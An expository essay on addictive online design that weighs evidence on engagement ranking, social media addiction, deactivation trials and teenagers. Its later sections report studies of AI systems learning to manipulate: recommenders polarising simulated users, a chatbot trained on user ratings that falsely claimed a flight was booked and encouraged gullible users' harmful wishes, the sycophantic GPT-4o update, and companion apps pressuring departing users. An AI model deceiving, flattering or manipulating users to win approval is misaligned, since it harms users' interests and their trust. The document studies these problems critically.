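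A further reply is that feeds without engagement ranking haven't made people noticeably happier. Readers in the Twitter audit reported feeling slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, after the ranked posts than after the newest ones. In the election trial, chronological feeds didn't make people warmer towards their political opponents. These results are a good reason to doubt that chronological feeds are the remedy, but they don't show that ranking by engagement is the best alternative, because chronological feeds aren't designed to find what users want either.

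### What would settle the matter

Most of this evidence concerns whole apps or feeds rather than single features. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so an ordinary A/B test can't distinguish them.

A video app could run a better test of autoplay. It could give 20,000 volunteers a month with autoplay and a month without, in random order, so that everyone had tried both. On a Sunday morning, it could then ask them which version they wanted for the next three months, with a day's delay before they could switch. Offering a dollar or two to accept the other version would separate people who cared from people who had picked at random.

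Suppose autoplay added 20 minutes a day to people's use of a product. If most people chose to keep autoplay on, the extra time would be largely welcome, and critics would need a different objection. If most people turned it off and three months later were still glad they had, the company could no longer cite those 20 minutes as evidence that users valued the product.

In such a trial, the company should train a separate ranking system on each group's behaviour, because otherwise each group's feed would partly reflect what the other group watched. To find out whether people use a feature only because their friends do, the company would have to switch it off for whole universities or groups of friends at once. The trial should last at least a year, since Facebook's notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it later.

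A choice made in advance isn't always the right one. Some people would turn autoplay off when they felt disciplined and later miss it. The company could therefore ask everyone to choose again every three months and count how many change their minds.

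## Whether heavy use is an addiction and damages well-being

Allcott and colleagues use an economic definition of addiction, under which someone can be mildly addicted to YouTube and lose only ten minutes a day. Doctors reserve the word for more serious problems. Whether heavy use makes people unhappy is a separate question, since a long commute can lower a person's mood without being an addiction.

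### What doctors mean by addiction

Addiction typically involves difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal symptoms and continued use despite harm, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. Psychiatrists formalise such signs as diagnostic criteria in two main manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11.

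The DSM and the ICD both recognise gambling disorder. The DSM requires at least four of nine symptoms within a year, such as betting ever larger sums for the same excitement, lying about gambling and gambling more to win back losses, along with significant distress or impairment. The ICD also recognises gaming disorder. People have it if they have lost control over their gaming, put it ahead of other interests and carry on despite the harm, usually for at least a year and badly enough to impair their family life, education or work. The DSM lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more research.

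Long hours alone aren't enough to diagnose an addiction under any of these rules. A girl who plays online games for five hours a day isn't ill if she sleeps, keeps up at school and sees her friends.

Neither diagnostic manual lists social media addiction, as *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes. For the 2013 edition of its manual, the American Psychiatric Association judged that gaming was the only form of heavy internet use with enough research to justify even a provisional entry. Researchers still disagree about the symptoms of social media addiction, and about whether to call it "excessive", "pathological" or "problematic" use. They also have to show that the behaviour is a problem in itself and not a sign of a different one. A woman who scrolls until dawn because depression keeps her awake may need treatment for depression. Kardefelt-Winther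 and colleagues (2017) would therefore exclude cases that another disorder explains better, as well as heavy use that is a choice or a way of coping.

ITIF says that social media addiction "cannot be diagnosed", and cites the EU's own research that it isn't a recognised disorder. The diagnostic manuals don't list it, but that doesn't show that nobody has the condition. The DSM moved gambling into its chapter on addictions only in 2013, although compulsive gambling had existed for centuries. Meta's lawyer told the Los Angeles jury that three of Kaley's mental health professionals never diagnosed her with social media addiction, but that also means little, since their manuals contained no such diagnosis.

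### How questionnaires can find too many addicts

Most estimates of how many people are addicted come from questionnaires, not from clinical interviews. Researchers usually adapt the questions from the symptoms of drug or gambling addiction, replacing the drug or the gambling with an app. The widely used Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has six questions, one for each component of Griffiths's definition of addiction, which people answer on a scale from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often").

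The same answers to a questionnaire about social media use can count as addiction under one published rule but not under another. For example, a woman might say that she *sometimes* thinks a lot about social media, feels an urge to use it more, uses it to forget her problems and fails to cut down, which scores 3 on each of four questions. If she very rarely feels restless without it and it very rarely harms her work, she scores 1 on each of the other two questions, for a total of 14 out of 30.

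| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At least "sometimes" on four of the six questions | Addicted |
| At least "sometimes" on all six | Not addicted |
| A total of 19 or more | Not addicted |
| A total of 24 or more | Not addicted |

Estimates of how many people are addicted to social media depend heavily on how addiction is defined. Cheng and colleagues (2021) combined studies from 32 countries and found that about 5 per cent of people met the strictest criteria and about 25 per cent met the loosest.

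Symptoms of drug addiction can also mean something different when researchers apply them to apps. Alcohol withdrawal can cause seizures, while someone who feels restless without her phone may be waiting to hear whether her sister has had the baby. To illustrate the problem, Satchell and colleagues (2021) adapted social media addiction questionnaires to measure addiction to *offline friends*. Their version classed 69 per cent of the 807 participants as addicts.

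Some studies treat a cut-off score as a diagnosis. In *Instagram addiction among doctors*, Kolsi, Messedi and colleagues (2023) studied 106 Tunisian doctors and counted those who scored above 37 on an Instagram scale as addicted. The doctors spent an average of 84.5 minutes a day on the app and opened it about three times. Some may have had a serious problem, but a score can't establish that without evidence of how Instagram affected their lives.

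Even a fairly accurate questionnaire overstates how common a rare condition is. If 20 people in 1,000 have a disorder, a questionnaire that detects 90 per cent of them will find 18. If it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980, it will add 98 healthy people, and the study will report a prevalence of nearly 12 per cent when the true figure is 2. The questionnaire can also miss people who have the disorder, since those with serious addictions often deny them. But when a condition is rare, there are far more healthy people to flag wrongly than ill people to miss.

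### Two per cent or more than ten

In a paper published in November 2025, the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood compared whether people call themselves addicted with the symptoms they report. According to Nautilus' *You may not need to slow your scroll*, they recruited 380 American adults for their first study, all of whom used Instagram at least monthly, and asked about symptoms such as withdrawal and conflict with the rest of life. Eighteen per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2 per cent reported enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. That 2 per cent is about eight people, so the true figure could easily be 1 or 4 per cent, but chance can't explain the gap between 2 and 18.

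Anderson and Wood think that most heavy users have a strong habit rather than an addiction. According to ScienceBlog, the cues for this habit include notifications, boredom and routine, and people can change it by altering the cues or making the app more awkward to open. This does not fully excuse companies, because they decide which notifications to send, and a habit can conflict with someone's goals without being a disease.

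In their second study, Anderson and Wood took another 824 users and led some of them to think of their social media use as an addiction. Those people felt less in control and, as Nature Asia (2025) reports, blamed both themselves and the platform more. Calling use an addiction may therefore do some harm. Anderson and Wood partly blame the news media, which write about social media "addiction" far more often than about social media habits.

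A year later, a commission of experts convened by *The Lancet Psychiatry* published a much higher figure. *Problematic internet use* (2026) reports the commission's estimate that such use may affect more than 10 per cent of the world's population. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features*, ends with "Is Basically Cooking the Human Brain", but the article describes no evidence about brains.

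The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. Anderson and Wood asked adults about one app, while the commission's category also covers gaming, gambling, shopping, some sexual behaviour and "cyberchondria", or compulsive searching about one's health. If six such problems each affected 2 per cent of people and nobody had more than one, 12 per cent would have a problem. The commission's threshold is also lower, since use counts as problematic if it damages someone's everyday life, relationships or work, with or without withdrawal symptoms. Someone may also spend too much time across five apps without being addicted to any of them.

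The higher figure is still rough. The commission acknowledges that studies use different definitions and measures, which makes them hard to compare. *Global action on problematic usage of the internet* (2025), which announced the commission, says that specific types of problematic use, such as problematic smartphone use, might be even more common than problematic internet use overall. A type can't be more common than the category that contains it, so the estimates must come from questionnaires that don't match. *Global Burden Of Problematic Internet Use*, a review of earlier reviews, covers problematic use of games, smartphones, social media and the internet in general. These categories overlap, and a teenager who can't stop watching TikTok could count towards the last three.

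The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026) quotes a description of the problem as "highly prevalent" and increasing. The best evidence for an increase comes from surveys that ask the same questions each time. A World Health Organization survey of adolescents, mostly in Europe, found that problematic social media use rose from 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2022. The pandemic began between those years, so the apps may not explain the whole increase.

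José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, objects to the category of "problematic internet use" in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet…* (2026). He argues that people do countless different things on the internet, so the term makes about as much sense as "problematic use of the urban environment". Gambling can ruin people online or in a casino, he says, and grouping it with lesser problems may make it look trivial. He also says that the commission left out prominent sceptics and reviewed the evidence selectively. His objection to the category is convincing, and it means that gamblers, gamers and scrollers have to be counted separately, but it doesn't show that fewer people are suffering.

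*Addictive online design* (2026), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in the same month as the Digital Fairness Act proposal, concludes that such design aims to maximise engagement and that the business model rewards it. But it describes the results for users cautiously, as "potential problematic uses" and "potential risks" to well-being, and it identifies gaps and points of debate in the science, including over how well different policies work. A government can reasonably regulate a potential risk, but it can't cite this report as proof that autoplay causes addiction.

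Even the lowest estimate, Anderson and Wood's 2 per cent, is worrying for an app as large as Instagram, which has 2 billion monthly users according to *Instagram Addiction in Italian Young Adults*. If the estimate held for all of them, 40 million people would be at risk of addiction to that app alone.

### What happens to people who leave

*Instagram Addiction in Italian Young Adults* cites a review which found that excessive and passive use often goes with depression, anxiety and loneliness in adults, although about a third of the studies also reported benefits. These associations can't show whether the apps cause harm, because lonely people may turn to their phones more. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who stops using the apps.

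In the autumn of 2018, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users about $100 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, and afterwards the group scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than the others on an index of well-being that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Before the 2020 American election, academics and Meta researchers ran a much larger study of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues published in 2025. One group deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the other for only the first week.

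The last column restates the results as movement along a line of 100 people ordered by well-being. It shows how far someone in the middle would move up if everyone else stayed the same.

| Experiment | Improvement (standard deviations) | Places gained out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, four weeks, 2018 | 0.09 | between 3 and 4 |
| Facebook, six weeks, 2020 | 0.06 | between 2 and 3 |
| Instagram, six weeks, 2020 | 0.04 | between 1 and 2 |

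These effects are small but not negligible. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues put the effect of leaving Facebook at 25 to 40 per cent of the typical effect of psychological treatments such as therapy. In the 2020 study, most of the benefit of leaving Facebook went to people over 35, and most of the benefit of leaving Instagram went to women under 25. The researchers treated those comparisons as exploratory, so another study should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

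Some newer studies report much larger benefits. Castelo and colleagues (2025) blocked the internet on people's smartphones for two weeks, leaving them calls, texts and their computers. On average, symptoms of depression improved more than they typically do with antidepressants in trials. But the block removed work email and the news as well as the feeds, so the benefit could have come from losing any of them. Calvert and colleagues (2025) found that depressive symptoms fell by about a quarter among young adults who gave up social media for a week. The participants had chosen to take the break and the study had no randomised comparison group, so some might have felt better that week anyway.

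A weakness of all these trials is that participants know whether they have left the platform. Someone who has heard for years that Facebook is bad for her may expect to feel better without it, and say that she does. The trials may also miss the people with the worst problems, because a person who can't bear to give up Instagram is unlikely to volunteer.

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments on social media and well-being and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed trials of a few days with trials of several weeks. They argued that heavy users may feel worse in a very short trial because they are in withdrawal. Their objection is reasonable, and researchers can test it by checking whether heavy users'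 mood dips in the first days of a trial and then recovers.

A more basic limit is that someone who quits a platform alone still lives among people who use it. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) avoided this problem by studying Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges from 2004. After it arrived, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The evidence pointed to students' unfavourable comparisons with one another as a cause.

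Facebook's spread through the colleges provides some of the best evidence that a social network can harm its users, but it complicates the case against engagement-optimised design. Facebook had no news feed, autoplay or ranking system trained on clicks at the time. A company could remove every feature critics call addictive, and students might still be harmed by seeing photographs of parties they had missed.

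### The dispute over teenagers

Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Haidt says that between about 2010 and 2015, phones replaced play for children in the United States and several other countries. He argues that children lost sleep, attention and time with friends, that some became addicted, and that social media harmed girls most. He adds that a child can't escape these harms by quitting alone, because her friends will still be on their phones.

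The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that she and hundreds of other researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and found no effects, small ones or mixed results. Many of the correlations may exist because troubled teenagers spend more time online. The timing is suggestive, but many other things changed in the same years. Odgers worries that alarm about phones will distract from the real causes of mental illness in young people.

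Much of the argument is over how to interpret small correlations. Orben and the psychologist Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his collaborator Jean Twenge replied that this average combined television with Instagram and boys with girls. They put the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at about 0.15 to 0.2.

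Suppose 15 per cent of girls are depressed. Among girls whose use is one standard deviation above average, a correlation of 0.06 would imply a depression rate of about 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of 0.2 a rate of about 20 per cent. The rise to 20 per cent would matter a great deal if social media caused all of it, but a correlation can't show how much of the rise social media causes.

More screen time may not always mean lower well-being. *Adolescent Attachment to Parents and Peers and the Use of Instagram* describes an earlier study by Przybylski and Netta Weinstein, in which teenagers who used screens moderately had better well-being than those who used them excessively or not at all. But teenagers who don't use screens may differ in other ways, such as having poorer parents, which could explain their lower well-being.

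The two sides agree more than their public claims suggest. In a 2022 study, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found that heavier social media use among British adolescents predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, around 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Haidt could cite this in support of protecting young adolescents, while Orben can point out that the effects were small and differed by age. They mainly disagree about how much proof a government needs before it acts. Haidt thinks that delaying social media would do a child little harm if he turns out to be wrong. His critics think it could do considerable harm to a lonely or gay teenager in a small town.

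The deactivation trials can't settle this, since nearly all their participants were adults. The finding that adults felt slightly better without Facebook is weak evidence about how TikTok affects 12-year-old girls.

### What Australia's ban can show

Australia has acted on a view like Haidt's. Since 10 December 2025 it has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

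That number is impressive, but it measures what the companies did rather than the children's well-being. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had more than one account, either on the same app or across several. The count doesn't show how many children opened new accounts with false ages or watched the same videos without logging in. Those children can still encounter autoplay and infinite scroll.

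Australia's online safety regulator is also following children and their parents over several years to see what changes. It will be hard to know what would have happened without the ban, because it began everywhere in the country on the same day. Researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over, but the two groups are friends with each other. If 15-year-olds leave Snapchat, it becomes duller for 16-year-olds, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

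Even if a ban clearly improved well-being, it would not show whether the design had caused the harm, because a ban removes the friends, the photographs and the bullying along with the infinite scroll. According to Wilkins, the *Lancet Psychiatry* commission's researchers think bans may be only stopgaps and would rather change the features, but neither the success nor the failure of a ban would show whether they are right.

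### From a platform to a feature, and from an average to a person

Trials of single features are rare, and most measure use, not well-being. Schaffner and colleagues had a group of Netflix viewers turn off autoplay and found that they watched less and in shorter sessions. Instagram tested hiding like counts and reported in 2021 that some people benefited and others found it annoying, so it made hiding them optional.

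The effects of a platform's features don't simply add up to its overall effect, because the effect of autoplay, for example, depends on what is playing. A feature could even harm people on a platform that benefits them overall. If a feed brings a man closer to his brother but keeps him up too late, a trial of leaving the platform might find no effect, while a trial of a night-time pause might find a benefit.

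Averages also hide differences between people. An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone who left Facebook felt very slightly better, or that 5 per cent of them improved by 1.2 standard deviations, enough to change their lives, while the rest did not change.

There is some evidence that people respond differently to social media. Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After looking at other people's posts, 46 per cent tended to feel better, 10 per cent felt worse and the rest felt much the same. The 10 per cent were only about six teenagers, so the exact share is uncertain. But an average over the whole group would have suggested that looking at posts was harmless or even pleasant, and would have hidden the fact that some felt worse.

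Defenders can fairly object that critics could use this argument to maintain any accusation, because a study might always have missed some harmed minority. Critics therefore need to say in advance which people are vulnerable, such as girls of 11 to 13, people with a history of depression or people who already sleep badly. If a trial finds no harm in any group the critics have named, they should become less confident in the accusation.

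### Studies that would decide the question

Small effects require large trials, which limits who can run them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 4,400 people in each group. If autoplay accounted for a quarter of that effect, a trial of autoplay would need about 70,000 in each. Few universities could afford a trial that large, but a large platform would only have to add a short survey to one of its ordinary tests.

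Trials could be much smaller if researchers first specified which people they expect to be vulnerable. If a feature lowered one group's well-being by half a standard deviation, a trial would need about 63 members of that group with the feature and 63 without. A clinic that treats teenagers with depression could recruit that many. A null result there would support the companies' case, since these are the people most likely to be harmed.

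For children, the trial should change the product for whole schools or year groups, so that no child is cut off from her friends. Orben and colleagues have designed such a trial in Bradford, which limits social media to an hour a day, with a curfew at night, for some year groups but not others. A further trial could leave hours of use unrestricted and remove one feature at a time. It should measure sleep with a wristband as well as a questionnaire, because knowing that the feed has changed is more likely to affect a pupil's answers than the wristband's readings.

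Determining whether heavy use is an addiction requires clinicians, who could interview a random sample of users, including many with low questionnaire scores, and look for lasting impairment that no other disorder explains. The interviews would show how many people the questionnaires wrongly count as addicted and how many they miss. The clinicians could then turn off autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling for a random half of those with a serious problem. If most of that half recovered within a few months, the design was keeping them ill, whatever the illness is called in diagnostic manuals. If they returned to the same six hours a day by tapping from one item to the next, they would need treatment more than a new interface.

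## Whether systems trained on engagement or approval learn to manipulate

Designers know what autoplay or a streak counter does because they specified it. With a ranking system or a chatbot, engineers instead choose a reward, such as clicks or users' approval, and training finds behaviour that earns it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that this behaviour can include changing what users want.

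In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks will learn to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than learn what people like and show it to them. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, he says, so an algorithm can get more clicks by making its users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, by the forum user zdgroff (2021), quotes the main passage.

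Russell claims both that an incentive to change users exists and that real systems already act on it. The first claim is much easier to demonstrate.

### Why it matters how far ahead a system looks

A one-step predictor picks the item most likely to be clicked now. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise total reward over a series of actions, so the system can pick an item that earns little reward now but leads to more clicks later.

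Suppose a system makes two recommendations to a woman who reads local news and has a mild interest in immigration. It can start with a local story or an angry article about immigrants. Suppose also that just seeing the angry article makes her much keener to read another.

| First recommendation | Chance of a click now | Best chance of a click next time | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local story | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
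| Angry article | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A one-step predictor compares the immediate rewards, 0.5 for the local story and 0.3 for the angry article, and shows her the local story both times. A reinforcement learner compares the totals over both steps, 1.0 if it starts with the local story and 1.2 if it starts with the angry article, so it starts with the angry article. Such systems usually multiply the second reward by a weight, γ, that is less than 1. The angry article still has the higher total if 0.3 + 0.9γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true whenever γ is above 0.5.

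A weaker effect can also be enough. Suppose the article changes only one reader in five, and the system can tell afterwards which ones. The average chance of a click next time is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. Over two recommendations, starting with the angry article gets an average of 0.88 clicks, compared with 1.00 without it. But if the change lasts, the system gains 0.08 clicks at every later step, and over four recommendations the angry article leads to 2.04 clicks instead of 2.00. People see hundreds of posts in a feed, so even a weak influence could increase total clicks if it lasted.

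The same calculation can favour showing people a beginner's chess lesson, which few click on but which gives some of them a hobby they are glad to have. So an incentive to change people is not always an incentive to harm them, but the system receives the same reward whether someone becomes a chess player or a bigot.

One-step predictors can also change people, but only as a side effect. If the woman had started with a 0.55 chance of clicking on the angry article, a one-step predictor would have shown it to her because it was the best choice at that moment, and she would still have become angrier.

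### What systems learned to do to simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that even when a system is restricted to one step, the incentive can return in another way. In one test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A program trained only on the current round should therefore refuse to cooperate, and with a standard training method it did refuse.

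The researchers then trained many such programs side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program still learned from one round at a time. But programs that happened to cooperate scored better and got copied, so cooperation often became dominant in large groups.

A company may do something similar when it runs A/B tests. Even if every version of its recommender predicts only the next click, a company that keeps whichever version gets the most use over a month could select the versions that change users in the ways most profitable to it. This is an inference from the experiment, and nobody has shown it happening in a real company.

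Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which simulated readers became more interested in any topic that the system put at the top. When training included copying, the system became accurate sooner, and the readers' interests changed faster and further. The experiment shows that a training method can speed up such changes, but it doesn't show that real readers change this way, because the researchers had built the drift into the simulated ones. They also tried moving each program between different groups of users so that it couldn't benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

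In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a system to recommend 30 political articles in a row to simulated users, drawing on left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. One user had a 40 per cent chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 10 per cent chance of clicking the others. Whenever users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click their own side's articles later.

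The system learned a three-part strategy for left-wing users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the series identifying their politics and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. For the rest, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use the strategy on centrists, whom the opposing articles couldn't change, but it did use it on polarisable users it hadn't been trained on.

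The result depends on the assumption that seeing the other side's views makes people more partisan. The best-known experiment behind that assumption, by Christopher Bail and colleagues in 2018, found a clear effect among Republicans but not Democrats.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that a crude alternative got about as many clicks by recommending articles at random for the first third of the series, then sticking to whichever source had done best. They find this worrying, because training kept producing the polarising strategy although a safer one was nearly as good. It is also somewhat reassuring, since a company that noticed the problem could fix it without losing many clicks.

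*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect in advance whether a recommender would shift its users' preferences. A company would use records of past clicks to train a model of how its users' preferences change, then simulate how a new recommender would affect them. The researchers define a "trust region" around changes they consider safe, based on the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They penalise a recommender for choosing items that users with those preferences wouldn't have valued.

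The table shows how simulated users valued what each recommender gave them, judged by three versions of their own preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences they ended up with | Preferences they started with | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

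A company that measured only engagement (the first column) would rate the reinforcement learner best. It got that engagement by shifting almost everyone towards the same preferences, which made them easy to predict. Before the shift, these users would have seen no value in what they were now watching. The one-step system shifted people's preferences in the same direction, but less.

The penalty largely solves this problem, but it reduces engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, yet their table shows a loss of 30 per cent. The loss was 14 per cent when they trained both systems on a model learned from past clicks, as a real company would have to. Few companies would voluntarily accept either loss. The trust region is also cautious by design. It would count against a recommender that taught someone to love opera, unless random videos would have had the same effect.

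### What audits of real recommenders have found

These experiments show that a system can have an incentive to change its users, and that standard training methods can teach it to act on that incentive. They don't show that any real user has been changed this way. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders have.

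There are reasons to doubt that real systems do much of this. X's feed, for example, ranks posts by adding up predictions of how a user will react to each one. Facebook and YouTube have worked on reinforcement learning, though, so the incentive may exist in parts of their products. But a system can learn to change people only if it can detect the benefit. zdgroff argues that any gain from making a user more predictable would be impossible to distinguish from noise, and tiny compared with the gain from showing her what she already likes. A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation for extreme content: people click on it, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them.

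A system that optimises only for immediate clicks could still radicalise people, since what they see may make them want more of it. Making a system look less far ahead should help if it has learned to change people to get more clicks later, but not if the change is a side effect of optimising for immediate clicks. In that case, the company has to stop ranking by clicks.

Researchers have mostly looked for such effects in political videos on YouTube. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. They found no evidence that recommendations were systematically leading people to far-right videos, and people's viewing on YouTube matched their tastes elsewhere on the web. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) followed 1,181 Americans and found that the audience for extremist channels was mainly people who already held resentful views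 about race and gender. These viewers had often subscribed to the channels or followed links to them from other sites.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of users' choices on YouTube from the effect of its recommendation algorithm. They gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then continued to watch what the real person had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The accounts that followed the recommendations had less partisan viewing, especially when the real person watched a lot of partisan videos.

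These audits are good evidence against the popular story that YouTube pushes moderates to the extremes, but weaker evidence against Russell's claim. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content, so the later studies describe the altered system. All three audits concern politics, and a system might have more success in increasing someone's interest in celebrity gossip. A viewer's "own choices" in 2021 may also partly result from what YouTube showed her in 2016.

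Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether recommendations influence political attitudes. They built a video site resembling YouTube and randomly varied how one-sided its recommendations became. This had little effect on attitudes across experiments with nearly 9,000 people. But the experiments were short, and the strategy Russell describes could work slowly.

Russell's stronger claim remains unproven. No published study has shown that a recommender in public use learned to change people's preferences because doing so would increase clicks.

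### Chatbots that learn from approval

The evidence on chatbots is more direct, because researchers can read what a chatbot writes and see which responses were rewarded. The reward is often approval from paid raters or from users who press a thumbs-up button. One known result is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to do several things that its safety training opposed:

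- It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, if they would rate it well for doing so.
- It told users that it had booked their flight when the booking system had returned an error.
- It left out the dangers when users asked whether to try something harmful.
- It agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated users exploitable, giving them descriptions which implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent. Even when only 2 per cent were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. They report that it could do this even when nothing explicitly stated that a user was gullible.

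Unlike the system in Russell's argument, this model didn't have to look far ahead. Its conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and it earned its reward by pleasing the person who was about to rate it. Longer conversations of up to ten steps produced no clear increase in harmful behaviour, but the training was too unstable to show whether they could. Limiting a chatbot to short-term rewards therefore doesn't protect users, because it can still manipulate them to win immediate approval.

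Two obvious remedies worked less well than the researchers had hoped. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce manipulation, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The booking assistant, for example, stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling, asking one user whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The trained models scored about as well as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

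Because language models played the users, the experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough for a chatbot to learn to do this. That is plausible, but a company also gets many ratings from sensible people discussing the same subjects, and it trains its chatbot with other rewards that discourage this behaviour.

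### The update that OpenAI withdrew

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, showed what can happen when those other rewards have less influence. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even 2 per cent of them would have been 10 million people.

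OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the model more sycophantic because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

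Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call".

This is the clearest public case of a reward for approval contributing to bad behaviour in a mass-market product. But the evidence is the company's account of its own mistake, and because the company made several changes at once, the account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It also shows only that the model became more agreeable to people in general, not that it singled out vulnerable users as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did.

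The users in the A/B test may have been sincere. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more neutral one. Those given the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the sycophantic chatbot was much less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user could therefore give such a conversation a thumbs-up and come back the next day even though it had left them worse off.

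### Companion apps that object to goodbyes

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn more when people talk to it for longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users say goodbye. In their data, users said goodbye in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones, so an app often has a clear signal that someone is about to leave.

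The researchers had a language model chat with six popular apps and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each. Five of the apps replied manipulatively an average of 37 per cent of the time, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. In some replies, the app told the user it was too soon to go. In others, it begged or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for well-being, never replied manipulatively.

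De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
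| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered it | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea not to leave, because it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

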